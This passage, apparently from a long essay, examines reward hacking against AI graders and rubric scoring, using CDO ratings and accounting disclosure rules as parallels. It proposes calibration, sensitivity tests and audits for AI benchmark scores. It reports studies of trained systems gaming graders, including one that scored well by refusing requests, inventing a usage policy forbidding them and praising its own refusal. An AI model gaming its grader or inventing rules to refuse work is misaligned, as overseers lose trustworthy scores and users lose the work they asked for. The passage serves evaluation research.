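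3. The system's answers become longer than any in the sample, and the extra length no longer helps the reader.
4. The score keeps rising with length while the answers get worse.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

J is the grader's score, $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, B is the total effect of the grader's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases B while average true quality stays flat or falls. B depends on the answer as well as the grader, so a bias that barely affects an untrained system's scores can have a large effect after training.

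### The curve from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when true quality starts to fall as a language model is trained to score well with a reward model. They needed far more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those choices, trained a language model to score well with a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

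One of their methods was best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far this moves the output from the system's ordinary responses with a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a d of about 2.4. The gold score followed the curve

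$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α is the rate at which quality first improves, and β sets how quickly further optimization undoes the improvement. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.1 and, for simplicity, a proxy score that rises by 1 for each unit of distance.

| Distance d | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

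True quality peaks at d = α/2β = 5 and falls back to its starting level at d = 10, where the proxy score is twice its value at d = 5. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell that true quality has fallen.

These values of α and β make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic for best-of-n, since reaching d = 5 would require choosing among about 200 billion responses. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the gold scores well for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that most laboratories use, the best fit was a similar curve, d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage.

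Random noise in the proxy cannot easily explain a fall in quality, because selecting on a noisy score should still improve quality, only by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those it was trained on. Their gold judge was also a model, so the experiment does not measure any difference between that judge's choices and what people want.

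Some newer methods train a system directly on preference judgments, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score.

### Recent results with rubrics and AI graders

The same rise and fall appears when an AI grader applies a written rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, using scores from a cheap grader, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 training steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the model on a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

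The scores from both graders rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 can make mistakes too, but being stricter by a fixed amount would not explain why its scores fell while the training grader's rose. Its errors could also have changed as the system changed, and Yang and colleagues could not rule this out from the scores alone. They therefore looked at the answers and at the criteria the training grader wrongly credited, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

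In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three leading models from different companies to check, at regular points in training, the individual criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

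A stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, kept this share between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. But AI judges preferred the trained system's answers only when they had the rubric, and without it they preferred the untrained system's. The trained system's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A better grader cannot fix this problem, because it comes from what the rubric leaves out.

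An outside grader can also be wrong about a system that never trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to imitate a stronger one, then used them to train other systems. One of these systems, based on Llama-3.1-8B, earned high scores even from the stronger grader by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited the request, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

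This also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training and is the default grader for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In creative writing, the system beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90 percent of comparisons, even though a person who had asked for a story would have noticed that the system hadn't written one.

The systems in these experiments were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and GPT-4o mini is an old and weak grader. The results are good evidence that the effect occurs with current training methods, but not good evidence of how large it is in the systems most people use.

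### Securities built to pass a rating model

Finance had a close parallel in CDOs, the securities behind AIG's swaps. Before the crisis, banks designed CDOs so that rating agencies would give most of each one the top rating, AAA. The rating mattered because some investors could buy only highly rated securities. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) describes this as tailoring a security's risk to the agencies' guidelines.

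Their simplest example has two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with a 10 percent chance, defaults and pays nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells a junior and a senior layer, or tranche, of $1 each, so the senior tranche loses money only if both bonds default. If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults, the chance that both default is

$$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

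| Correlation between defaults | Chance that the senior tranche defaults |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% |

Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche backed by them loses money only if both default. The tranche's chance of loss is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the bonds always default together. A rating model that assumes too little correlation between defaults will therefore overrate the tranche, and banks can profit by making more securities of the kind it overrates.

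This happened with mortgages, according to Sihan Shu, an investor who bet against CDOs at the hedge fund Paulson & Co. In *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, Shu says the rating agencies gave CDOs too much credit for diversification. A typical mortgage security already contained loans from California, Florida and New York, so pooling many of these securities produced the same mix of states.

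Pooling tranches a second time magnified any error. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. They combined the middle tranches of all 40 pools and divided this new pool into tranches. Its middle tranche qualified for a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' chance of default to 10 percent, that tranche lost half its expected payoff. Real securities of this type also did badly. Among CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 of 30 AAA tranches later fell to "junk" ratings.

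Designers could also test their work in advance. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and explained that designers had free access to the agencies' rating software and often knew the model's likely result before they asked for a rating.

The same study weakens the parallel in one respect, because much of the inflation did not come from the model. The AAA-rated share of the average CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's own model supported, and CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades later. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), confirms that the agency often adjusted results upward. Ratings were therefore bad partly because people overrode their model's results, whereas an AI grader's score usually goes straight into training.

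*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Each agency adjusted its results upward when its rival used more lenient assumptions, so a second rating was not an independent check.

AI training also searches for high scores much more intensively. Yang and colleagues' system generated 16 answers to each question, and training adjusted the system toward the higher-scoring ones for hundreds of steps. This process can produce a system that exploits its grader without anyone intending it. A CDO designer could recognize that a deal exploited the rating model and decide not to sell it, but a training program doesn't check for exploitation unless the developer adds that step.

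### Pay that depends on the marks

Pay can have a similar effect on people. The Credit Suisse traders who overstated bond prices were trying to meet profit targets, but a bonus can fill a bank's books with overvalued assets even if nobody alters a price. Suppose a bank can buy either of two loans for $900,000, the true value of each. The bank's model values one at $914,815 and the other at $895,000. A trader who receives 5 percent of any day-one gain earns about $741 by buying the first loan and nothing by buying the second. If every trader responds to this incentive, the bank will accumulate loans that its model overvalues.

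Other people in the CDO business were paid for volume. One manager told the Commission that fees for some CDOs fell by half over time, and the Commission notes that managers could make up the difference by creating more. Investors had taken a manager's own investment in a CDO as a sign of quality, but managers became less likely to invest. Coval and colleagues report that Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, so it had a strong interest in seeing these deals completed.

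An AI laboratory could create the same incentive by basing bonuses on a benchmark score. Staff could then gain by choosing the rubric, grader or version of the system that gives the highest score, without falsifying any results.

### Why calibration on past cases fails

These effects weaken calibration more than they weaken any other safeguard. Calibration relies on new cases resembling the old ones, and training can change a system's output in exactly the ways the grader misjudges. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, a developer could have measured the early gap of 29 points between the two graders and subtracted it from later scores. This would have lowered the final score from 72 percent to 43 percent, but the stronger grader gave about 28 percent. The corrected scores would also have hidden the decline after step 240.

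A grader's agreement rate on a fixed test can mislead in the same way. In a study by Liu and colleagues, it did not predict which graders would work well as training targets. The study compared graders that reason before scoring with graders that score directly. After tuning, the two types differed much less in their agreement with the stronger grader. But systems trained against the direct graders soon got falling scores from the stronger grader, while those trained against the reasoning graders got high scores.

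The AI grader for the Remote Labor Index became less accurate on newer systems, even though there was no evidence that anyone had trained them on its scores. Training a system directly on a grader's scores is another reason to repeat the calibration, with new human verdicts on that system's work. Agreement among several AI graders is also weaker evidence after such training, because one trick can raise the scores they all give.

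### Remedies that researchers have tested

A grader held out of training can show when to stop. In the medical experiment, stopping near step 240 would have kept the best version. But the stronger, held-out grader cost 20 times as much as the training grader, so Yang and colleagues could afford it only for periodic checks. The invented usage policies in Liu and colleagues' study are a reminder that a held-out grader can be fooled too. And if a developer uses it to choose among many versions, its score for the winner will be too high, for the reasons Hu and Tang describe.

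Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs no second grader. They had the system write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric shrank as the system learned to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four main experiments, this measure reached its best value within 100 training steps of the three-model panel's highest score. But it cannot detect a flaw in the rubric itself.

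Changing the rubric during training also helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30 to 50 percent of its criteria at each step, so that no shortcut worked every time. For the 8-billion-parameter system, removing about half raised the average score from the stronger grader late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 points in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when they kept every criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubric defects before training, which developers could combine with this method.

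Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, since they show the reward model the kinds of responses the system now produces. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might achieve. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of

$$\beta\,d\,\ln k$$

With β = 0.1 and d = 10, two rounds add 0.69 in total, three add 1.10 and four add 1.39, so each new round adds less than the last. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and leaves the effect of random noise unchanged.

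Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains flattened after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. The most reliable approach was to train each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restart the system from its original version. Systems that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. The "human" labels came from a larger reward model. Labels from real people would be noisier and far more expensive.

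## Which disclosure rules transfer to AI scores?

When a system learns to exploit its grader, the developer can publish a rising score without knowing that the system's work is getting worse. Accounting disclosures let investors see how much a firm depended on its own estimates, though they did not stop banks from reporting bad values. Several of these disclosures could similarly show how much an AI score depends on a learned grader. The AI counterparts below are inferences, because no AI reporting standard borrows them from accounting. AI researchers have, however, proposed some of the same practices for other reasons. Most of these disclosures would cost a developer little, but calibration, the most useful, is expensive because people must judge a sample of each new system's work.

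### Levels

A fair value takes the level of its weakest significant input. A developer could label AI results the same way.

| Level | Weakest significant evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An observed outcome | A client pays for a report, or a maintainer merges the code |
| 2 | A fixed check or a human verdict | Unit tests, or the reviewers for the Remote Labor Index |
| 3 | An AI grader or reward model | A rubric score for a research report |

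Whether an input is significant depends on the claim. Suppose unit tests grade 95 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and an AI grader grades the other 5. The AI grader can change the total by at most 5 points. If the developer claims an improvement of 20 points, the result belongs in Level 2. If the developer claims 3 points, the grader could account for the whole improvement, and the result belongs in Level 3. A result would usually stay in Level 2 if the AI grader only compares answers with a reference answer and the developer has shown that the grader rarely makes mistakes.

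Human verdicts are harder to classify. A reviewer who isn't paying for the work resembles a broker who quotes a price without having to trade at it. People also contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges keep the same preference when two answers swap places. The best AI graders tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, while people were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

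That is a good reason not to treat one person's judgment as the truth. But it does not show that AI graders are better than people, because a grader that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

A human verdict seems to belong in Level 2 if qualified reviewers see the finished work, do not know which system produced it and apply a published standard. Someone else can then repeat the review and measure how much the verdicts differ. A quick rating from one non-expert is closer to Level 3. A verdict reaches Level 1 only when the reviewer is the client and acts on the verdict, as Epoch AI did when it automated part of its charting.

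This label would add one line of text to each result. Its main weakness is that readers may mistake it for a grade of accuracy. Level 3 values are sometimes better, as with mortgage servicing rights, and broken tasks can make a Level 2 coding score inaccurate.

Developers might also seek a better label by testing only what a program can check and no longer measuring reports and advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, similarly warns that automated grading can favor qualities that are easy for machines to score over the ones evaluators care about.

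### Calibrating a grader

A bank calibrates its model to the price it paid. A developer can calibrate a grader to human verdicts by having experts check a sample of the work it scored. Rearranging the earlier formula for a grader's acceptance rate, a, gives the true share of good work, h, from the shares of good and bad work it accepts, t and f:

$$h = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

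Suppose a grader passes 60 percent of 1,000 outputs, and human checks show that it passes 90 percent of good work and 30 percent of bad work. The corrected share of good outputs is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50 percent. This matches the grader's 600 passes, since 500 good outputs would give 450 passes and 500 bad ones would give 150.

The developer then releases a new model, which scores 72 percent. With the old error rates, the formula corrects this to 70 percent. But the new model may write more persuasively, so that the grader now passes half of its bad work.

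| | Old model | New model, old error rates | New model, true error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Good work passed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad work passed | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Corrected share of good work | 50% | 70% | 55% |

The true gain is 5 points, but the raw scores show 12, and the out-of-date correction increases that to 20. Calibrating once and reusing the result can therefore be worse than not calibrating.

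The reason is that the denominator enlarges every difference between scores. With t at 90 percent and f at 30 percent, a real gain of 10 points raises the grader's pass rate by only 6 points, so the formula scales the 6 back up to 10. It also enlarges any difference caused by a change in the grader's errors.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good work differs between the new work and the calibration sample, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. They consider this a reasonable assumption when the grader and its instructions have not changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on two language models that answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores from an AI grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and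 correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was more accurate.

The grader was much worse at judging Gemma than Qwen. It was 38 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one from Qwen, but only 9 points more likely from Gemma. Estimating the grader's error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

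Fiedler's two models are small and the case is extreme. On mathematics questions, the error rates for the two models did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost exactly equal. Evidence of similar error rates is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction when two systems are close.

### How much a small human sample can show

Even up-to-date error rates are estimates. Suppose experts check another 200 randomly chosen outputs from the old model and find 100 good and 100 bad. The grader passes 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. The formula still gives 50 percent, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points either way. If the developer ignored the 1,000 AI scores and reported only the experts' 200 verdicts, the margin would be about 7 points. Using the AI scores makes the estimate less precise here because the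 formula divides by t − f, which magnifies the error in each rate.

Prediction-powered inference uses the AI scores more carefully. It starts from the human verdicts and adjusts them only for signs that the human sample was unusual:

$$\hat h = h_m + \lambda\,(a_n - a_m)$$

Here $h_m$ is the share of the human sample that experts accepted, $a_m$ is the share of the same sample that the grader accepted, and $a_n$ is the share of the larger set that it accepted. The weight λ sets how much to rely on the grader.

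Suppose experts accept 53 percent of their sample, and the grader accepts 64 percent of that sample but only 60 percent of the larger set. The sample was probably a little better than the rest. With a weight of about one-half, the method lowers the experts' 53 percent by half the grader's 4-point gap, to 51 percent. A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the original method, which subtracts the grader's average overstatement on the sample from its score on the larger set.

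*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of each method. The table applies them to the old model, with 1,000 AI scores and 200 human verdicts.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores alone | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Human verdicts alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Correction formula | 50% | ±10.3 points |
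| Prediction-powered, weight of 1 | 50% | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight (0.52) | 50% | ±5.7 points |

The AI scores alone give the smallest margin, but that margin ignores the grader's bias, and the resulting range misses the true value. With the best weight on the AI scores, 200 human verdicts are as precise as about 290 without them, a useful but modest gain. More AI scores would not help much. Even with an unlimited number, a margin of 2 points would require about 1,500 expert verdicts. In the study by Feng and colleagues, researchers took 10.4 minutes on average to compare two similar answers. At that speed, 1,500 verdicts would take 260 hours, and judging long reports would take much longer.

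A better grader reduces the number of human verdicts needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using AI scores only if their squared correlation with human verdicts is at least about 0.4, and calls a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. In this example, the grader's squared correlation is 0.375 for the old model and just under 0.2 for the new one. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human verdicts, but even 15 are too few for a precise answer. If experts accepted about half of 15 outputs, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points.

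Developers often justify a grader by reporting high agreement with people. Arawjo simulated studies in which two systems were equally good and counted how often uncorrected AI scores showed a significant difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, these false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call almost perfect. This is probably because a grader with little random error makes even a small bias look statistically significant.

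Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the work being scored, so a developer must normally collect new verdicts for each system. The correction formula lets a developer reuse old verdicts, which saves work but gives wrong results when the new system fools the grader more often than earlier systems did. Collecting new verdicts is therefore safer for claims of progress. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to leaderboards. It combines a limited number of human votes with an AI grader's predictions and reports a range of possible ranks for each system.

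Neither method can correct errors in the human verdicts. If the experts and the grader both miss an invented source, the corrected score will still include that error.

### Reconciling two scores

The Level 3 reconciliation separates gains in value from purchases, sales and transfers. An AI benchmark score can also rise for several reasons, and a developer could publish a similar table to separate them.

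| | Points |
|---|---|
| **Old system, as first published** | **52** |
| New version of the grader | +5 |
| Faulty tasks removed | +2 |
| Larger budget for each task | +4 |
| New system | +3 |
| **New system, as published** | **66** |

The new system accounts for 3 points of the 14-point headline gain. The other changes may all be sensible, but a customer who already uses the old system with the larger budget would gain little by switching.

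Such changes occur. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, Claude Fable 5 had a larger budget than the other new systems and, at first, fewer projects.

To fill in the grader line, the developer scores the old system's stored outputs with both versions of the grader. For the task line, the developer only has to recompute the average over the remaining tasks. The budget line takes the most work, because the developer has to run the old system again, and it may no longer be available. The order of the changes also affects how many points each line gets. For example, if the old system scores 59 and the new system would score 60 with the old budget, the new system contributes 1 point and the budget contributes 6. A developer should therefore keep the same order each time or publish the results for both orders.

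Keeping the same grader forever would avoid one line of the table, but a grader can become less accurate when it scores newer models' answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained graders on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell in all nine combinations of grader and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

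The updated graders also judged the older answers reasonably well, performing between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than graders trained on those answers. A developer who replaces a grader can therefore usually rescore old outputs with the new one. The study tested specially trained graders, so a general-purpose model that grades from written instructions may perform differently over time.

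The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends most of the necessary records. It asks evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare systems, to number each version of an evaluation, and to log both the system's work and the grader's judgments. It also warns that a commercial provider may change how it runs a model, which could alter a grader even if its name stays the same.

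A reconciliation cannot reveal the problem in the calibration example, because the developer kept the same grader, tasks and setup. The table would attribute all 12 points to the new model, including those that came from the grader passing more bad work.

### Testing how sensitive a score is

IFRS 13 requires a bank to disclose how much a value would change under other reasonable assumptions. A developer can do the same for the calibration example, without any new human verdicts, by repeating the correction with several values for the share of bad work the grader passes.

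| Bad work passed | Corrected score for the new model |
|---|---|
| 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |

"Between 55 and 70 percent" is a less impressive result than 70, but it is a fairer description of what the developer knows.

The pass mark can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose a grader rates reports as poor, usable or excellent. System A gets 10 percent poor, 80 percent usable and 10 percent excellent, while System B gets 30, 30 and 40 percent. System A leads by 90 to 70 if "usable" is good enough, but System B leads by 40 to 10 if only "excellent" counts. Publishing all three shares would let each customer choose a pass mark.

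Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove a related limit on ranking systems from AI scores without human verdicts. On a pass-or-fail scale, the scores can be enough to determine the true ranking of several systems if the grader treats them all alike and is more likely to pass good work than bad. With three or more grades, even infinitely many scores may not determine the ranking, because different patterns of grading error could produce the same scores but imply different rankings. They suggest varying the assumptions about the grader and reporting how the ranking changes, which is close to the IFRS requirement.

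The most obvious test is rescoring with other graders, which is cheap compared with expert review. Another is swapping the order of two answers, which requires only one extra grader call per pair. But if the same trick fools several graders, their scores can fall within a narrow range and still be wrong.

A developer could also choose the alternative graders that give the narrowest range, just as a bank decides which assumptions are reasonably possible. Naming the graders before seeing any scores would limit this.

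### Withholding a day-one gain

International accounting rules bar a bank from immediately reporting a profit that exists only because its own model values an asset above the price it paid. A similar rule for AI would let a developer publish a score from an uncalibrated grader, but not claim on that evidence alone that the new system is better.

In the calibration example, this would stop the developer from announcing a gain of 12 or 20 points, but it might also prevent a true claim. With 200 expert verdicts and 1,000 AI scores for each model, prediction-powered inference would estimate a gain of about 5 points with a margin of error of more than 8, so the developer could not rule out that the new model was worse. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 600 verdicts per model. Testing both models on the same tasks would usually reduce that number, because differences in task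 difficulty would affect both.

Large gains could satisfy the rule more easily. If the new model had scored 84 percent, the corrected figure would be 90 percent with the old error rates and 85 percent if the grader passed half of the bad work. Both are far above the old model's 50 percent. A reasonable version of the rule would therefore allow a claim that holds at every plausible error rate, but someone other than the developer should decide which rates are plausible.

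Fiedler similarly proposes that when a grader separates good from bad work poorly, or its error rates differ between two systems, researchers should weaken their claim rather than look for the correction that gives the most favorable result.

The comparison with accounting is weaker here than for the other disclosures. The passage of time can justify recognizing a bank's deferred gain, but it does not make an AI score more reliable unless somebody collects new evidence. A bank's competitors must also follow the rule, whereas a developer that waits for human verdicts may lose customers to one that does not. If the experts check only easy tasks, the developer can satisfy the rule without learning much about the work customers care about.

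### What developers and researchers report now

Current practice falls well short of these disclosures. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies that used AI graders in healthcare. They report that:

- 36 did no testing for bias in the grader
- 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three
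- none tested whether the grader's verdicts stayed stable over time
- 27 relied only on graders from the GPT family.

Li and colleagues point out that a grader and a system from the same family may lack the same medical knowledge. Their agreement would then look like accuracy. Most of the studies were early research, and only one grader was in regular use, so these gaps had probably not yet affected many patients.

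Basic statistics are also rare. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, in which only 16 percent reported any statistics.

Reports on leading AI systems describe what was tested more fully than who tested it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation and 1.30 for its limitations, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how developers chose and paid them. The scores measure how fully a report covers each subject, not how good the evaluation was, and newer reports may do better. The paper also recommends stating when a result becomes obsolete, for example after further training. A calibrated grader could have the same kind of expiry condition.

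Official guidance is recent and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft on automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments on it until March 31, 2026. Separately, NIST used results from 22 language models to show how statistical models can measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced another draft, on real-world impact and outcomes. The draft lets each organization design its own assessment, so two organizations' results may not be comparable.

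The International Network's guidance from July 2026 builds on NIST's benchmark draft and comes closest to the accounting disclosures.

| Disclosure | What the International Network recommends |
|---|---|
| Level | Document how a benchmark grades responses, but no label for the type of evidence |
| Calibration | Check AI graders against human judgments on a representative sample, and consider prediction-powered inference |
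| Reconciliation | Keep graders the same, number versions and save logs, but no breakdown of a change in score |
| Sensitivity | Consider several graders or rubrics |
| Day-one gain | No equivalent |

The guidance includes no minimum size for the human sample and no request that evaluators publish the grader's error rates. Fiedler's checklist for researchers includes the error rates, with confidence intervals, and whether the calibration came from the same system. A reader needs both to repeat the correction.

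## Which forms of outside challenge transfer to AI?

A developer that publishes its grader's error rates still decides who measures them and which work they are measured on. Banks have less freedom because auditors, control staff, supervisors and trading partners can dispute their valuations. The table pairs each kind of challenge with its nearest counterpart for AI scores. Most pairings are inferences, though AI researchers have proposed audits that borrow from financial ones.

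| Challenge in finance | Counterpart for an AI score | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own estimate | Experts judge a fresh sample of the work | Exists for a few benchmarks |
| Later events | Someone follows scored work into use | Mostly missing |
| Backtest with a penalty | A grader loses its standing after too many errors | Missing |
| Auditor with access to records | Outside evaluators inside the laboratory | Exists for safety claims |
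| Audit opinion | Published reviews of benchmarks | Exists on a small scale |
| Audit standards and inspectors | An accreditation and inspection body | Proposed |
| Counterparty | A customer who pays by result | Exists, but mostly in private |

### Is a second AI grader a second opinion?

The easiest way to get another estimate is to have a second model score the same work. How much this adds depends on how often the two graders make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad work. The formula for the chance that two bonds both default, p² + ρp(1 − p), also gives the chance that both graders accept the same bad report, where p is 0.2 and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

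| Correlation between the graders' errors | Bad work that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 20% |

A developer that assumes the two graders' misses are independent would expect one bad report in 25 to get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, about one in eight would.

Models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but large, accurate models made similar errors even when from different developers.

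Random guessing is a generous comparison, since people also pick some wrong options more often than others. Answering a question also differs from grading an answer, although Krumdick and colleagues found that graders do much worse on questions they cannot answer themselves.

A grader may also favor its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own text from other writers' with 73.5 percent accuracy, and that models preferred their own text more strongly as they became better at recognizing it. GPT-4 is an old model, but in Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, Hong found that current models still favored their own output, even over better human work. This shows bias because the human work was better, whereas a model that prefers its own text is not biased if that text is superior.

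An auditor may not own shares in a client or audit its own work. A grader from the same developer as the system it grades would fail a similar independence test. A grader from another company would pass, but could still share training data, blind spots and a rubric with the developer's own grader. The three outside models in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments could not supply what the shared rubric left out. An auditor who accepted the bank's 2 percent default rate and only repeated the arithmetic would likewise get $914,815 again.

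A check is more independent when it uses different evidence. For example, an expert can write a reference answer before seeing the AI's, and a reviewer can open the 3D model or run the code. The human reviewers for the Remote Labor Index provide something close to an auditor's own estimate, but nobody does this for most long research reports.

### Following scored work into use

An auditor may learn in February what a loan valued in December was worth. A developer could get similar evidence by storing the grader's verdict on each piece of work and later recording what the client did with the work. Software is the easiest place to start, because many projects keep a public history of which changes they merged and which they later reversed.

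Clients usually see only the work the grader passed. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 reports and passes 600, and clients accept 450 of those. The developer learns that 150 passes were wrong but nothing about the 400 rejected reports, even if 50 of them were good. A bank likewise never finds out whether the borrowers it turned away would have repaid. The developer could learn something about the rejected reports by sending a random 40 of them to experts, who would find five good ones on average.

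The reason for a rejection matters, as it does for the later sale of a loan. A client may turn down a good report because the project was canceled.

### A grader that misses too often

Banks with too many exceptions in a backtest must hold more capital. Under a comparable rule for graders, a developer might state that no more than 5 percent of its grader's acceptances are wrong. Outside experts would then check 100 randomly chosen acceptances, and if they found 10 or more errors, the developer could not use that grader for published claims until it had recalibrated it.

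| True share of wrong acceptances | Chance of 10 or more errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 99.8% |

The test rarely fails a grader that meets the 5 percent standard, and it nearly always fails a very bad one. But it would pass a grader with twice the permitted error rate almost half the time. The AI grader for the Remote Labor Index would have failed by a wide margin on GPT-5.5's work, because at least 28 of its 43 acceptances were wrong.

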